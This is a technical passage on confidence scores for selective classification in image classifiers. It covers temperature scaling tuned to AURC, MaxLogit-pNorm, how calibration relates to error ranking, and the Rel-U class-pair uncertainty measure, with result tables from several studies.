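Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Unlike rescaling the final scores, this can change how predictions rank by confidence, because the softmax combines the scaled logits differently for each image. Most people fit $T$ to improve calibration, which is a separate aim. To improve the ranking, Cattelan and Silva instead choose the $T$ with the lowest AURC on hold-out data. AURC changes only in jumps, as predictions swap places, so it has no useful gradient, and they try every value from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01.

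A temperature below 1 shrinks the tail. At $T=0.25$, the MSP rises from 0.52 to 0.999999997 for input A and from 0.71 to 0.98 for input B, so A moves ahead. As the temperature falls from 1, the order flips at about 0.87.

At very low temperatures the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. To see why, separate the runner-up from the rest of the softmax sum:

$$\frac{1}{\text{MSP}(z/T)}-1=e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}\left(1+\sum_{j=3}^{C}e^{-(z_2-z_j)/T}\right).$$

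Taking logarithms and multiplying by $-T$ gives a quantity that increases with the scaled MSP and therefore ranks predictions identically:

$$(z_1-z_2)-T\log\left(1+\sum_{j=3}^{C}e^{-(z_2-z_j)/T}\right).$$

This is the logit margin minus a correction for the other classes. The bracket lies between 1 and $C-1$, so the correction is at most $T\ln(C-1)$ and vanishes as $T$ goes to zero. With 1,000 classes, the maximum is about $6.9\,T$. Both scores rank two predictions in the same order if their margins differ by more than this maximum. The margins of A and B differ by 4, so any temperature below 0.58 ranks A first.

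Very low temperatures have two drawbacks. First, they remove the influence of genuine rivals along with that of the tail. An image with logits of 5, 4, 4 and 4 is more ambiguous than one with 5, 4, 0 and 0, but their margins are equal, so the scaled MSP barely separates them near $T=0$. Second, rounding can create ties. In single precision, the value for input A at $T=0.25$ becomes exactly 1, as it would for many other confident predictions. Xia and colleagues use double precision to limit such errors, and computing the margin directly avoids them.

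### Dividing by the norm

The score that did best in the 84-network study leaves out the softmax altogether. MaxLogit-pNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of an image's logits from each of them, divides by the p-norm of the result, and takes the largest value:

$$s_p(z)=\frac{z_1-\mu}{\left(\sum_{k=1}^{C}|z_k-\mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

For input A the mean is 0.009, so centring leaves 6.991, 1.991 and 998 values of −0.009. With $p=5$, the 998 small values contribute almost nothing to the norm, the runner-up contributes about 0.2% as much as the top logit, and the score is 0.9996. For input B the mean is −1.981, so centring leaves 9.981, 8.981 and 998 values of −0.019. The runner-up contributes 59% as much as the top logit, and the score is 0.91. A now scores higher than B, as it did with the lower temperature.

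The exponent $p$ plays much the same part as $1/T$. A line of algebra shows how close the two are:

$$\text{MSP}(z/T)=\frac{e^{z_1/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}=\left(\frac{e^{z_1}}{\left(\sum_k (e^{z_k})^{1/T}\right)^{T}}\right)^{1/T}.$$

The inner fraction is the largest entry of the vector $e^{z}$ divided by that vector's p-norm, with $p=1/T$. The outer power does not affect the ranking. Temperature scaling at $T=0.2$ therefore ranks predictions by the largest entry of $e^{z}$ divided by the vector's 5-norm, without centring. MaxLogit-pNorm applies the same operation to the centred logits.

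Leaving out the exponential removes most of the tail without also suppressing the middling logits that may belong to real rivals. After centring, most of the tail is near zero, and raising a number near zero to the fifth power makes it negligible. In EfficientNet-B3, the ratio of the combined weight of the classes ranked 100th and lower to the runner-up's weight fell from 2 to 0.005 with the tuned temperature and to 0.024 with MaxLogit-pNorm.

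The score also depends on ratios of logits, whereas the softmax depends on differences. Doubling all the logits of one image doubles its margin but leaves $s_p$ unchanged, so the score in effect measures each image on its own scale. For large $p$, the ranking depends on the ratio of the second-largest centred logit to the largest, provided no negative centred logit exceeds the second-largest in magnitude. This is equivalent to ranking by the relative margin $(z_1-z_2)/(z_1-\mu)$, much as using a low temperature is equivalent to ranking by the absolute margin $z_1-z_2$.

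Centring matters because the level of the logits is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every logit of input A leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but without centring the input's score drops from 1.00 to 0.43. Most of the 84 networks already had logits with a mean near zero, so centring made no difference to them, but the few others gained considerably. Centring also makes the method usable when a service returns only probabilities, because the logarithms of the probabilities are the logits minus a constant, and subtracting the mean removes that constant.

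With two classes, the method gives every prediction the same score. Centring turns the logits into $m/2$ and $-m/2$, where $m$ is the margin, and dividing the larger one by their $p$-norm gives $2^{-1/p}$ whatever the margin. Cattelan and Silva used datasets with many classes, where this problem does not arise, but MSP is the better choice for a binary classifier.

### Results on 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested all the ImageNet classifiers that come with the PyTorch library and some from another public collection, including networks singled out in an earlier benchmark by Galil and colleagues. For each network, they randomly split the 50,000 validation images into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated the procedure for 10 splits. They combined each fixed score with each transformation. A softmax-based score applied after the p-norm transformation has both a temperature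 and $p$ to tune.

EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16 show the range of outcomes. Plain MSP ranks errors badly for EfficientNet-V2-XL but well for VGG16, an older and less accurate network. The table gives NAURC, where lower is better.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL, fixed | Tuned $T$ | p-norm | VGG16, fixed | Tuned $T$ | p-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
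| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | – | 0.173 | 0.205 | – | 0.205 |
| Max logit | 0.768 | – | 0.169 | 0.338 | – | 0.202 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.194 | 0.172 | 0.197 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Negative Gini index | 0.449 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.184 |

(The dashes mark scores whose ranking a temperature cannot change.)

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalising each image's logits takes the max logit from the worst score in the table to the best, with an NAURC 62% lower than that of MSP. Error AUROC also improves, from 0.773 to 0.874, so the gain does not come only from a few very confident errors that weigh heavily in AURC. The plain logit margin, which needs no tuning, achieves most of the gain, with an NAURC of 0.194. On VGG16, the same margin does worse than MSP, and no other score in the table beats MSP.

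Cattelan and Silva compared methods by their average reduction in NAURC relative to MSP across all 84 networks. They counted reductions below 0.01, and any increases, as zero.

| Score | Fixed | Tuned $T$ | p-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| Softmax margin | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Logit margin | 0.055 | – | 0.062 |
| Max logit | 0 | – | 0.069 |
| Negative entropy | 0 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
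| Negative Gini index | 0 | 0.058 | 0.068 |

The choice of score hardly matters in the last column. Max logit leads by less than 0.001, and Cattelan and Silva consider differences below 0.003 invisible on a risk-coverage curve. MaxLogit-pNorm's advantage is that it has only one constant to tune, so it needs little hold-out data. Its average gain of 0.069 includes the networks that gained nothing. The 58 networks that did gain improved by roughly 0.10 on average.

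They also refitted three more elaborate methods from other researchers to minimise AURC. A weighted mix of scaled and unscaled MSP reached 0.058, no better than temperature scaling alone. A mix of MSP and the second-highest class probability reached 0.039. A temperature that varies with the entropy of each prediction reached 0.063, still short of the p-norm. This last result suggests that adjusting the scale for each image helps.

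Counting losses as zero assumes that the user will notice them and go back to MSP. Cattelan and Silva include this fallback in their method, comparing the new score with MSP on held-out data and keeping MSP if the new score does not help. The fallback is essential because without it, MaxLogit-pNorm would raise the NAURC of AlexNet from 0.223 to 0.240 and that of VGG16 from 0.184 to 0.202. The averages are slightly optimistic because they are computed with the fallback decided on test results, whereas a user has to decide from the tuning images. With 5,000 tuning images, wrong decisions should be rare and have little effect.

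The exact value of $p$ matters much less than the fallback. The study repeated the comparison with $p$ fixed at the same value for every network:

| $p$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain of MaxLogit-pNorm | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.069 |

Using $p=5$ or $p=6$ throughout loses less than 0.001, so on ImageNet the labelled images are needed mainly to decide whether to use the method. The Euclidean norm, $p=2$, which an earlier technique used to normalise logits during training, delivers less than a quarter of the gain. A small exponent gives the tail logits more influence on the norm. Suppose the top logit is 7 and the 998 tail logits are +1 or −1 instead of 0. With $p=2$, the tail logits together contribute 20 times as much as the top logit to the sum inside the norm. With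 $p=5$, they contribute 6% as much.

### What happens to the link with accuracy

The four sizes of MNASNet, whose ranking quality went up and down as the network grew, show the repair's effect on a family of models. The fallback applies to the third size.

| MNASNet size | Accuracy | NAURC, MSP | NAURC, repaired | AURC, MSP | AURC, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.8% | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.118 | 0.112 |
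| 0.75 | 71.2% | 0.306 | 0.197 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| 1.0 | 73.5% | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 1.3 | 76.5% | 0.327 | 0.183 | 0.097 | 0.068 |

The 1.3 version is the most accurate of the four, but with MSP the 1.0 version has a lower AURC. After the repair, AURC falls with each increase in accuracy. The same pattern holds across all 84 networks, where Cattelan and Silva report that the rank correlation between accuracy and AURC becomes "extremely close to 1". They conclude that a repaired network's accuracy almost entirely determines how well it does at selective classification.

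Part of that correlation arises because AURC depends on the error rate. The change in NAURC is more informative: across the 84 networks, it ranges from 0.15 to 0.44 with MSP and from 0.15 to 0.23 with the repair. Among the repaired networks, the more accurate ones also tend to have lower NAURC. The pattern also holds for the coverage available at a fixed target accuracy, which is closer to what a user needs.

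This removes a trade-off for someone choosing a network. At the picture archive's 2% target, ViT-B/32-SAM with MSP accepts 36.2% of the photographs and the repaired EfficientNet-V2-XL accepts 55.3%, so the more accurate network is again the better choice. Comparing the two networks by MSP alone would have favored ViT-B/32-SAM.

### Tests by other researchers

Beyond ImageNet, Cattelan and Silva tested a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-100 and an EfficientNet-V2-XL adapted to recognise pet breeds. Both gained, the EfficientNet mainly at low error rates. Two networks are weak evidence for a general claim, and Xia and colleagues (ICLR 2025) provide a more informative test. They had trained networks that differed only in the strength of label smoothing, so they could check whether normalising the logits undoes the damage caused by label smoothing.

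Normalising the logits largely repairs the confidence ranking of networks trained with smoothing. In the tests, $p$ was chosen between 1 and 8 on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, and the remaining 40,000 were used for evaluation. Normalisation greatly improved the smoothed ResNet-50 and brought the smoothed vision transformer close to its unsmoothed counterpart. The street-scene network and a CIFAR-100 network behaved the same way. Networks trained without smoothing hardly changed. This matches the split between the 58 networks that gained and the 26 that did not, and it suggests that normalisation mostly restores a ranking that training had spoiled and adds little to one that was sound.

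Their explanation starts from the observation that, at equal MSP, a smoothed network has larger top logits on its errors than on its correct predictions. They prove that adding a constant to a set of positive logits lowers the normalised score while leaving the softmax unchanged, so normalisation lowers the scores of predictions with large top logits. The proof does not quite fit the method they tested, because they centred the logits first, which cancels any added constant.

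The observation still makes sense if the top logit indicates where the remaining probability is. Input A has an MSP of 0.52 and a top logit of 7, and nearly all the rest of its probability is in the tail. Suppose another image has the same MSP but a top logit of 12, and again 998 logits near zero. Those 998 classes can hold only about 0.3% of the probability, so a close rival must hold the other 47 or 48%. At equal MSP, a larger top logit is thus a sign that the remaining probability is concentrated in a close rival rather than scattered over many unlikely classes. On this reading, Xia and colleagues' account and Cattelan and Silva's account of the tail describe the same pattern.

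A user with no labelled hold-out data cannot tune anything or check the fallback, and for that user the practical question is whether to switch from MSP to the plain logit margin. Heng and Soh recommend the margin, which generally beat MSP in their 2025 experiments. They also prove it optimal under two conditions: the MSP equals the chance of being correct, and the classes below the runner-up hold far less probability than the runner-up does. In that case

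$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\approx\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{z_1-z_2},$$

so the margin increases with the odds of a correct prediction. But under these conditions MSP is optimal too, and the two scores rank predictions alike. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the margin would do better. Any advantage has to come from cases that break the conditions, such as input A, where the lower classes hold 135 times as much probability as the runner-up.

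Heng and Soh also note that temperature does not affect the margin's ranking, and *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* likewise cites its insensitivity to the scale of the logits as an advantage. This helps when a network's logits are all too large or too small by the same factor, but not when the distortion varies from image to image. On balance, the margin improved results across the 84 networks, though not for every one. It lowered the NAURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL by 0.25, but raised that of VGG16 by 0.02 and that of AlexNet by 0.04. If a network was trained with label smoothing, that is a reason to expect a gain.

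## Does calibrating the probabilities improve the ranking of errors?

A confidence score is calibrated if, among predictions with a score of 0.9, about 90% are correct. Calibration sometimes also improves the ranking of errors, depending on which part of the network's output the calibrator changes and whether the network was overconfident or underconfident.

### Calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. With $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions in bin $b$,

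$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

The earlier five predictions were scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the third was wrong. If one bin covers scores above 0.75 and another covers the rest, the upper bin has an accuracy of 1 and an average confidence of 0.85, while the lower bin has an accuracy of 0.67 and an average confidence of 0.6. Weighting each bin's gap by its share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.067, or 0.10. Moving the boundary to 0.65 raises the ECE to 0.26, so two ECEs are comparable only if they use the same bins.

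### Calibrators that see only the final score

The simplest calibrators map each prediction's MSP to a new number. If the mapping is strictly increasing, as it normally is in beta calibration, the ranking stays the same.

Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. In the example, the upper two scores become 1 and the lower three become 0.67, so three predictions now tie. Counting a tie as half, error AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the error had scored higher than two correct predictions. If the error had scored lowest, the same tie would have lowered error AUROC from 1 to 0.75. In a real network, the order within a bin usually carries some information, so ties usually make the ranking worse. Ties also limit the choice of threshold. In the example, a user can accept either 40% of the predictions or all of them, but no fraction in between.

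More bins mean fewer ties. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) proves that, in two-class problems, binning with $B$ bins lowers the AUROC by at most order $1/B$. A similar bound holds for error AUROC. If the bins hold equal shares of the $N$ predictions and stay in order, each error ties with at most $N/B$ correct predictions, and each tie lowers the number of correctly ranked pairs by at most 0.5. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, error AUROC therefore falls by at most $1/(2aB)$, or about 0.05 with ten bins and 95% accuracy.

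Binning can change the order of the bins, because a bin with higher confidence can have lower accuracy. Swapping the top bins could help for EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose most confident predictions are wrong more often than those just below them. Isotonic regression prevents such swaps by fitting the best step function that never decreases. Where accuracy falls as confidence rises, it gives the affected predictions the same confidence. *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) describes isotonic regression as a general form of binning that learns the number and limits of the bins from the data.

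Both methods come from two-class problems. The traditional extension to many classes, one-versus-all, calibrates each class's probability separately, which can change the predicted class. It also leaves few positive examples for calibrating each class, since 25,000 ImageNet images contain only about 25 of each. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) proposes calibrating only the top probability, using whether the prediction was correct as the yes-or-no target. This does not change the predictions, as a post-hoc confidence estimator must not.

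### Calibrators that change the logits

Temperature scaling often passes for a monotone method that cannot affect the ranking. That is true only with two classes, where the scaled MSP is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}},$$

which increases with the logit margin at every temperature. With three or more classes, predictions can change places, as inputs A and B did when the temperature fell below 0.87.

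Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, accept that this can happen but argue that it is very rare, because two predictions swap only at isolated temperatures, where the sums $\sum_{j\ge2}e^{-(z_1-z_j)/T}$ for the two inputs are equal. But the crossing only has to lie somewhere between the fitted temperature and 1, so every temperature below 0.87 reverses A and B. Over a wide enough range, many pairs can cross.

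Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own factor. Dirichlet calibration uses a full, regularized matrix, so each class's new logit can depend on all the old ones. On ImageNet, vector scaling fits roughly 1,000 parameters and Dirichlet calibration roughly 1,000,000. Both can change the predicted class as well as the ranking, and both tend to overfit when there are many classes.

The 2024 study compared these calibrators on 26 ImageNet classifiers and on several smaller datasets. For ImageNet, it used half of the 50,000 validation images for calibration and half for testing. The table gives error AUROC for three of the networks. For isotonic regression and histogram binning, it uses the versions that calibrate only the top probability.

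| Calibrator | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-L/16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8053 | 0.8585 | 0.9209 |
| Beta calibration of the top probability | 0.8053 | 0.8585 | 0.9209 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.8049 | 0.8583 | 0.9187 |
| Histogram binning | 0.7996 | 0.8485 | 0.8469 |
| Temperature, fitted to log-likelihood | 0.8593 | 0.8616 | 0.9201 |
| Vector scaling | 0.8560 | 0.8433 | 0.9271 |
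| Dirichlet calibration | 0.8558 | 0.8432 | 0.9271 |

Histogram binning gave the best calibration but the worst ranking of errors. Across the ImageNet ResNets, it cut the ECE from 0.153 to 0.006, while temperature scaling cut it to 0.027. On ResNet-50, binning slightly lowered error AUROC, while temperature scaling raised it by 0.054. On CIFAR-10, binning lowered error AUROC by 0.074, which is more than the limit for ten equal bins. This can happen if most predictions fall into one bin or if several bins have the same measured accuracy, and both are likely when nearly all predictions are correct.

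Temperature scaling raised error AUROC on 23 of the 26 ImageNet classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it almost never reorders predictions. Vector scaling raised AUROC on 16. The study's results for vector and Dirichlet scaling are mixed, although Rabanser and Papernot cite it as evidence that both methods consistently make the ranking worse. These results are also harder to interpret than the others because both methods can change the predictions themselves.

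### One temperature, two aims

The standard fit chooses the temperature that gives the true classes the highest average log-probability on hold-out data. This is a convex problem in one variable, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports solving it in ten iterations. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the fit achieves. Write $z_{i,k}$ for the logit of class $k$ on example $i$, $p_{i,k}(T)$ for its scaled probability and $y_i$ for the true class. At the best temperature,

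$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i}=\sum_i\sum_k p_{i,k}(T)\,z_{i,k}.$$

On average, the true class's logit must equal the expected logit under the network's own probabilities. This condition sets the overall level of confidence but doesn't compare one prediction with another, so the temperature that satisfies it may be far from the one that gives the best ranking.

Cattelan and Silva measured both calibration (ECE) and the ranking of errors (NAURC). The gains in NAURC are averages over the same 84 ImageNet classifiers as before. The ECEs are also for ImageNet classifiers, but the paper does not specify which ones.

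| Score | ECE | Average gain in NAURC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.131 | 0 |
| MSP, temperature fitted to log-likelihood | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| MSP, temperature fitted to AURC | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| MSP after p-norm, fitted to AURC | 0.108 | 0.068 |

Fitting the temperature by likelihood removes most of the calibration error and achieves about two thirds of the ranking improvement possible with a single temperature. Fitting it to AURC achieves the full improvement but leaves the probabilities almost as badly calibrated as before. The two fits differ much more on EfficientNet-V2-XL, where the likelihood fit lowers NAURC only to 0.351 and the AURC fit lowers it to 0.196. On VGG16, the likelihood fit makes the ranking very slightly worse.

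Better calibration can make the ranking of errors slightly worse. The top-probability approach can also be applied to temperature scaling, by fitting the temperature to whether each prediction is correct. This penalises confident errors more directly and usually lowers average confidence. For the four ConvNeXt networks on ImageNet, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports that this cut the average ECE from 0.037 to 0.023, but error AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.004 on each network. Lower confidence means a higher temperature, which moves the ranking further from the logit margin's ranking.

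The same mechanism probably explains why researchers disagree about whether calibration improves the ranking. Calibrating an underconfident network requires a temperature below 1, which often improves the ranking. Calibrating an overconfident network requires a temperature above 1, which gives more weight to the tail of unlikely classes. Zhu and colleagues found that many popular calibration methods, including some that act during training, make confidence worse at separating correct predictions from errors. In their account, these methods mostly lower average confidence to match accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy and found that temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the ranking. Many of the ImageNet networks whose ranking improves are underconfident, so those gains can be consistent with both findings.

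More flexible temperatures add little. Ensemble temperature scaling uses the score

$$w_1\,\text{MSP}(z/T)+w_2\,\text{MSP}(z)+\frac{w_3}{C}.$$

The last term is the same for every prediction, so it can help calibration but not ranking. Entropy-based temperature scaling gives each input its own temperature,

$$T(x)=\log\bigl(1+e^{\,b+w\log \bar H(x)}\bigr),$$

where $\bar H(x)$ is the entropy of the softmax output divided by the number of classes, and $b$ and $w$ are fitted constants. If $w$ is negative, the flattest outputs get the lowest temperatures. These are two of the methods that Cattelan and Silva refitted to AURC. The ensemble ranked no better than a single temperature, and the entropy-based version only slightly better.

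### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot ask how far a selective classifier falls short of a perfect ranking, and why. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, a perfect ranking has an accuracy of 1 among accepted predictions up to coverage $a$, and of $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The selective-classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is this ideal accuracy minus the real one, and its average over all coverages is the excess AURC. They bound the gap measured on a test set by five terms:

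$$\widehat\Delta(c)\le\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

The Bayes term is the noise that remains because the input does not fully determine the label. The approximation term is the accuracy the classifier loses, on the inputs it accepts, compared with the best possible classifier. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It equals the average chance of being correct for the best choice of inputs at that coverage, minus the average for those actually accepted. The statistical term shrinks with the square root of the test set's size. The last term covers imperfect training, changes in the data and smaller problems such as tied scores.

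Suppose a two-class network classifies equal numbers of day and night photographs. It always picks the likelier class, which is correct with probability 0.9 for each day photograph and 0.7 for each night photograph, but it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. Its ECE is zero because its overall accuracy is also 0.8. At 50% coverage, a perfect ranking would have an accuracy of 1, while this network has an accuracy of 0.8 because its scores are all equal and it can only accept photographs at random. Accepting only day photographs would raise the accuracy to 0.9, so 0.1 of the 0.2 gap is ranking error that a better score could remove. The other 0.1 would remain with any score, because nothing in a day photograph shows whether its true label is the less likely class.

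The example also shows that the five terms do not add up exactly to the gap. The average noise among the accepted photographs is 0.2, and adding the ranking error gives 0.3, which is more than the actual gap. The terms also interact, since a better classifier often ranks its errors better.

In practice, noise can be the main source of excess AURC. For Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, excess AURC was 0.107 overall, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Part of that difference must come from differences in accuracy, because excess AURC does not fully correct for them.

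The paper concludes that monotone calibration methods have only a limited effect on the gap. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that contains an earlier version of the work, says that they "cannot reduce the gap". The stronger wording is correct for strictly increasing maps of the final score, but it does not apply to temperature scaling with more than two classes.

In the day-and-night example, no function of the confidence can improve the ranking, because every prediction has the same score. Calibrating the two kinds of photograph separately would give scores of 0.9 and 0.7, which would make the ranking as good as possible. Multicalibration generalises this by requiring the scores to be calibrated within many groups of inputs at once. Unlike a low ECE, it constrains the ranking, but achieving it may require information that the final score no longer contains.

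### When to calibrate, when to rank, and when to do both

The picture archive needs only a good ranking. It can find the cut-off for a 2% error rate by checking labelled hold-out photographs, so the scale of the score doesn't matter. A hospital that can review a fixed number of scans each day also needs only a good ranking.

Calibration is enough to estimate how many labels in a collection are wrong. If the scores are calibrated for that collection and the average confidence is 0.93, about 7% of the labels are wrong, even if the scores rank errors poorly.

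Calibration and ranking both matter when the cost of an error varies from case to case. By Chow's rule, if a wrong label costs ten times as much as a human check, the archive should accept predictions with at least a 0.9 chance of being correct. For photographs that will be used as evidence in court, a wrong label might cost a hundred times as much, which raises the cut-off to 0.99. These cut-offs make sense only if the scores are probabilities, and even then a poor ranking would waste the reviewers' time.

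In that case, the ranking should come first. The user tunes the temperature or the p-norm to minimize AURC, then fits an increasing curve from the new score to the observed accuracy. The second step works even for MaxLogit-pNorm, whose values are not probabilities. Fitting the curve with isotonic regression creates some ties, but these changed error AUROC by less than 0.001 on the 26 ImageNet classifiers. The opposite order fails because retuning the temperature for ranking undoes the calibration. The ECE of 0.104 after the AURC fit is therefore no reason to avoid that fit, since the second step can correct the probabilities while keeping the better ranking.

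## Can labelled mistakes teach a better confidence score?

Calibration uses labelled hold-out predictions to correct the scale of a score. The same labels can train a meta-model, a second model that predicts whether the frozen classifier is right. With unlimited examples, a meta-model trained with squared error or cross-entropy to output 1 for correct predictions and 0 for wrong ones would approach the ideal score $q(x)$, the chance that the prediction is correct. But an accurate classifier makes few mistakes to learn from. At 95% accuracy, 10,000 labelled images contain 500 errors, and a flexible model can fit all 500 without learning anything that generalizes to new errors. Meta-model methods differ mainly in how they deal with this shortage.

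### Learning which classes the network confuses

MSP, entropy and the Gini index pay no attention to which classes share the probability. A network that gives 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to dog gets the same score as one that gives 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to lorry, even if it often mistakes dogs for cats and never mistakes lorries for cats. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, proposed a score called Rel-U that learns the difference. It reads only the softmax probabilities, written here as a row vector $p$ with the classes in a fixed order:

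$$s(x)=p\,D\,p^{\top}=\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j.$$

The entry $d_{ij}$ sets how much uncertainty a split between classes $i$ and $j$ adds. A high $s$ means an uncertain prediction, so the confidence score is $-s$.

The matrix should give low values on correct predictions and high values on errors, which leads to the objective

$$\min_D\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E[\,pDp^{\top}\mid\text{right}\,]-\lambda\,\mathbb E[\,pDp^{\top}\mid\text{wrong}\,],$$

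where $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 weights the two groups. $D$ must be symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal and no negative entries, and the sum of its squared entries may not exceed a constant. Without that last limit, scaling $D$ up could lower the objective forever. The objective is linear in $D$, so its gradient is the same everywhere. The best matrix points directly against the gradient, with zeros in place of any entries that would be negative:

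$$d_{ij}=\frac1Z\max\Bigl(0,\;\lambda\,\mathbb E[p_ip_j\mid\text{wrong}]-(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E[p_ip_j\mid\text{right}]\Bigr)\quad(i\neq j).$$

The constant $Z$ only rescales the scores. Fitting Rel-U therefore takes two averages and a subtraction, with no iterative training.

Suppose there are three classes (cat, dog, lorry) and five labelled predictions. The three correct ones have probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The two wrong ones have (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

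| Pair of classes | Average $p_ip_j$, wrong | Average $p_ip_j$, right | Entry at $\lambda=0.5$, unscaled | Entry at $\lambda=0.75$, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.180 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| Cat and lorry | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Dog and lorry | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.020 |

With $\lambda=0.5$ and the matrix scaled so that the cat–dog entry is 1, a new prediction of (0.6, 0.4, 0) has an uncertainty of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, while (0.6, 0, 0.4) has an uncertainty of 0. Both predictions have an MSP of 0.6 and a Gini index of 0.48, with the index's sign reversed so that high means uncertain.

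The zero entries are also a risk, because a photograph with probabilities of 0.51 for lorry and 0.49 for cat would get an uncertainty of 0, the same as one with a probability of 1 for lorry. A larger $\lambda$ makes such zeros rarer. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the uncertainty of (0.6, 0, 0.4) rises from 0 to 0.08 on the same scale. Dadalto and colleagues found that $\lambda$ values of 0.5 or more worked better, and they suggest using the share of correct predictions as the default.

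If every off-diagonal entry has the same value $d$, the score becomes

$$d\sum_{i\neq j}p_ip_j=d\Bigl(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Bigr),$$

which is $d$ times the Gini index and ranks predictions exactly as DOCTOR's $D_\alpha$ does. Rel-U returns to this case when the formula gives zero for every pair. With only two classes there is a single pair, so Rel-U always ranks like MSP.

The quadratic form also can't account for which of two classes is more often mistaken for the other. Even if a network calls dogs cats far more often than it calls cats dogs, 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog gets the same uncertainty as the reverse, because $p_ip_j=p_jp_i$. An asymmetric matrix would not help, because both entries for a pair of classes would multiply the same product. The matrix also grows quickly, from 45 free entries for ten classes to 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for ImageNet's thousand.

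### How much of Rel-U's lead comes from tuning

Dadalto and colleagues tested Rel-U on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two architectures and five training methods, 20 settings in all. They reported FPR95, which here is the share of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. The table gives the results for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. ODIN is MSP with a tuned temperature and a small, tuned perturbation of the input image.

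| Training method | MSP | ODIN | DOCTOR | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 42.9% | 38.3% | 34.9% | 32.7% |
| LogitNorm (normalises logits in training) | 58.3% | 55.7% | 65.5% | 65.4% |
| Mixup | 53.5% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| OpenMix (mixes in outside images) | 46.0% | 43.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| RegMixup (adds mixup to the ordinary loss) | 50.5% | 45.6% | 40.9% | 37.7% |

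Rel-U alone was best in 11 of the 20 settings and tied with DOCTOR in three more. ODIN was best in all four settings with LogitNorm, where Rel-U did worse than plain MSP on three of the four networks. These results are for one threshold. Error AUROC was similar for all the methods, and Rel-U's AURC was only slightly better.

The comparison also gives Rel-U an unfair advantage over MSP, because Rel-U, DOCTOR and ODIN each had a temperature and a perturbation tuned on hold-out data, while MSP had neither. ODIN is MSP with this tuning added. On the ResNet-34 trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the tuning lowers MSP's 42.9% to 38.3%, which removes nearly half of Rel-U's 10.2-point lead without using a matrix of class pairs.

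A second experiment, on calibration, shows the matrix's effect without the tuning, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5 and no perturbation. It compared both scores before and after fitting a temperature.

| Network and data | DOCTOR, raw | DOCTOR, calibrated | Rel-U, raw | Rel-U, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 31.1% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 27.7% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 44.4% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
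| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 24.3% | 23.0% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 40.0% | 38.7% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.0% | 55.4% | 51.7% | 53.0% |

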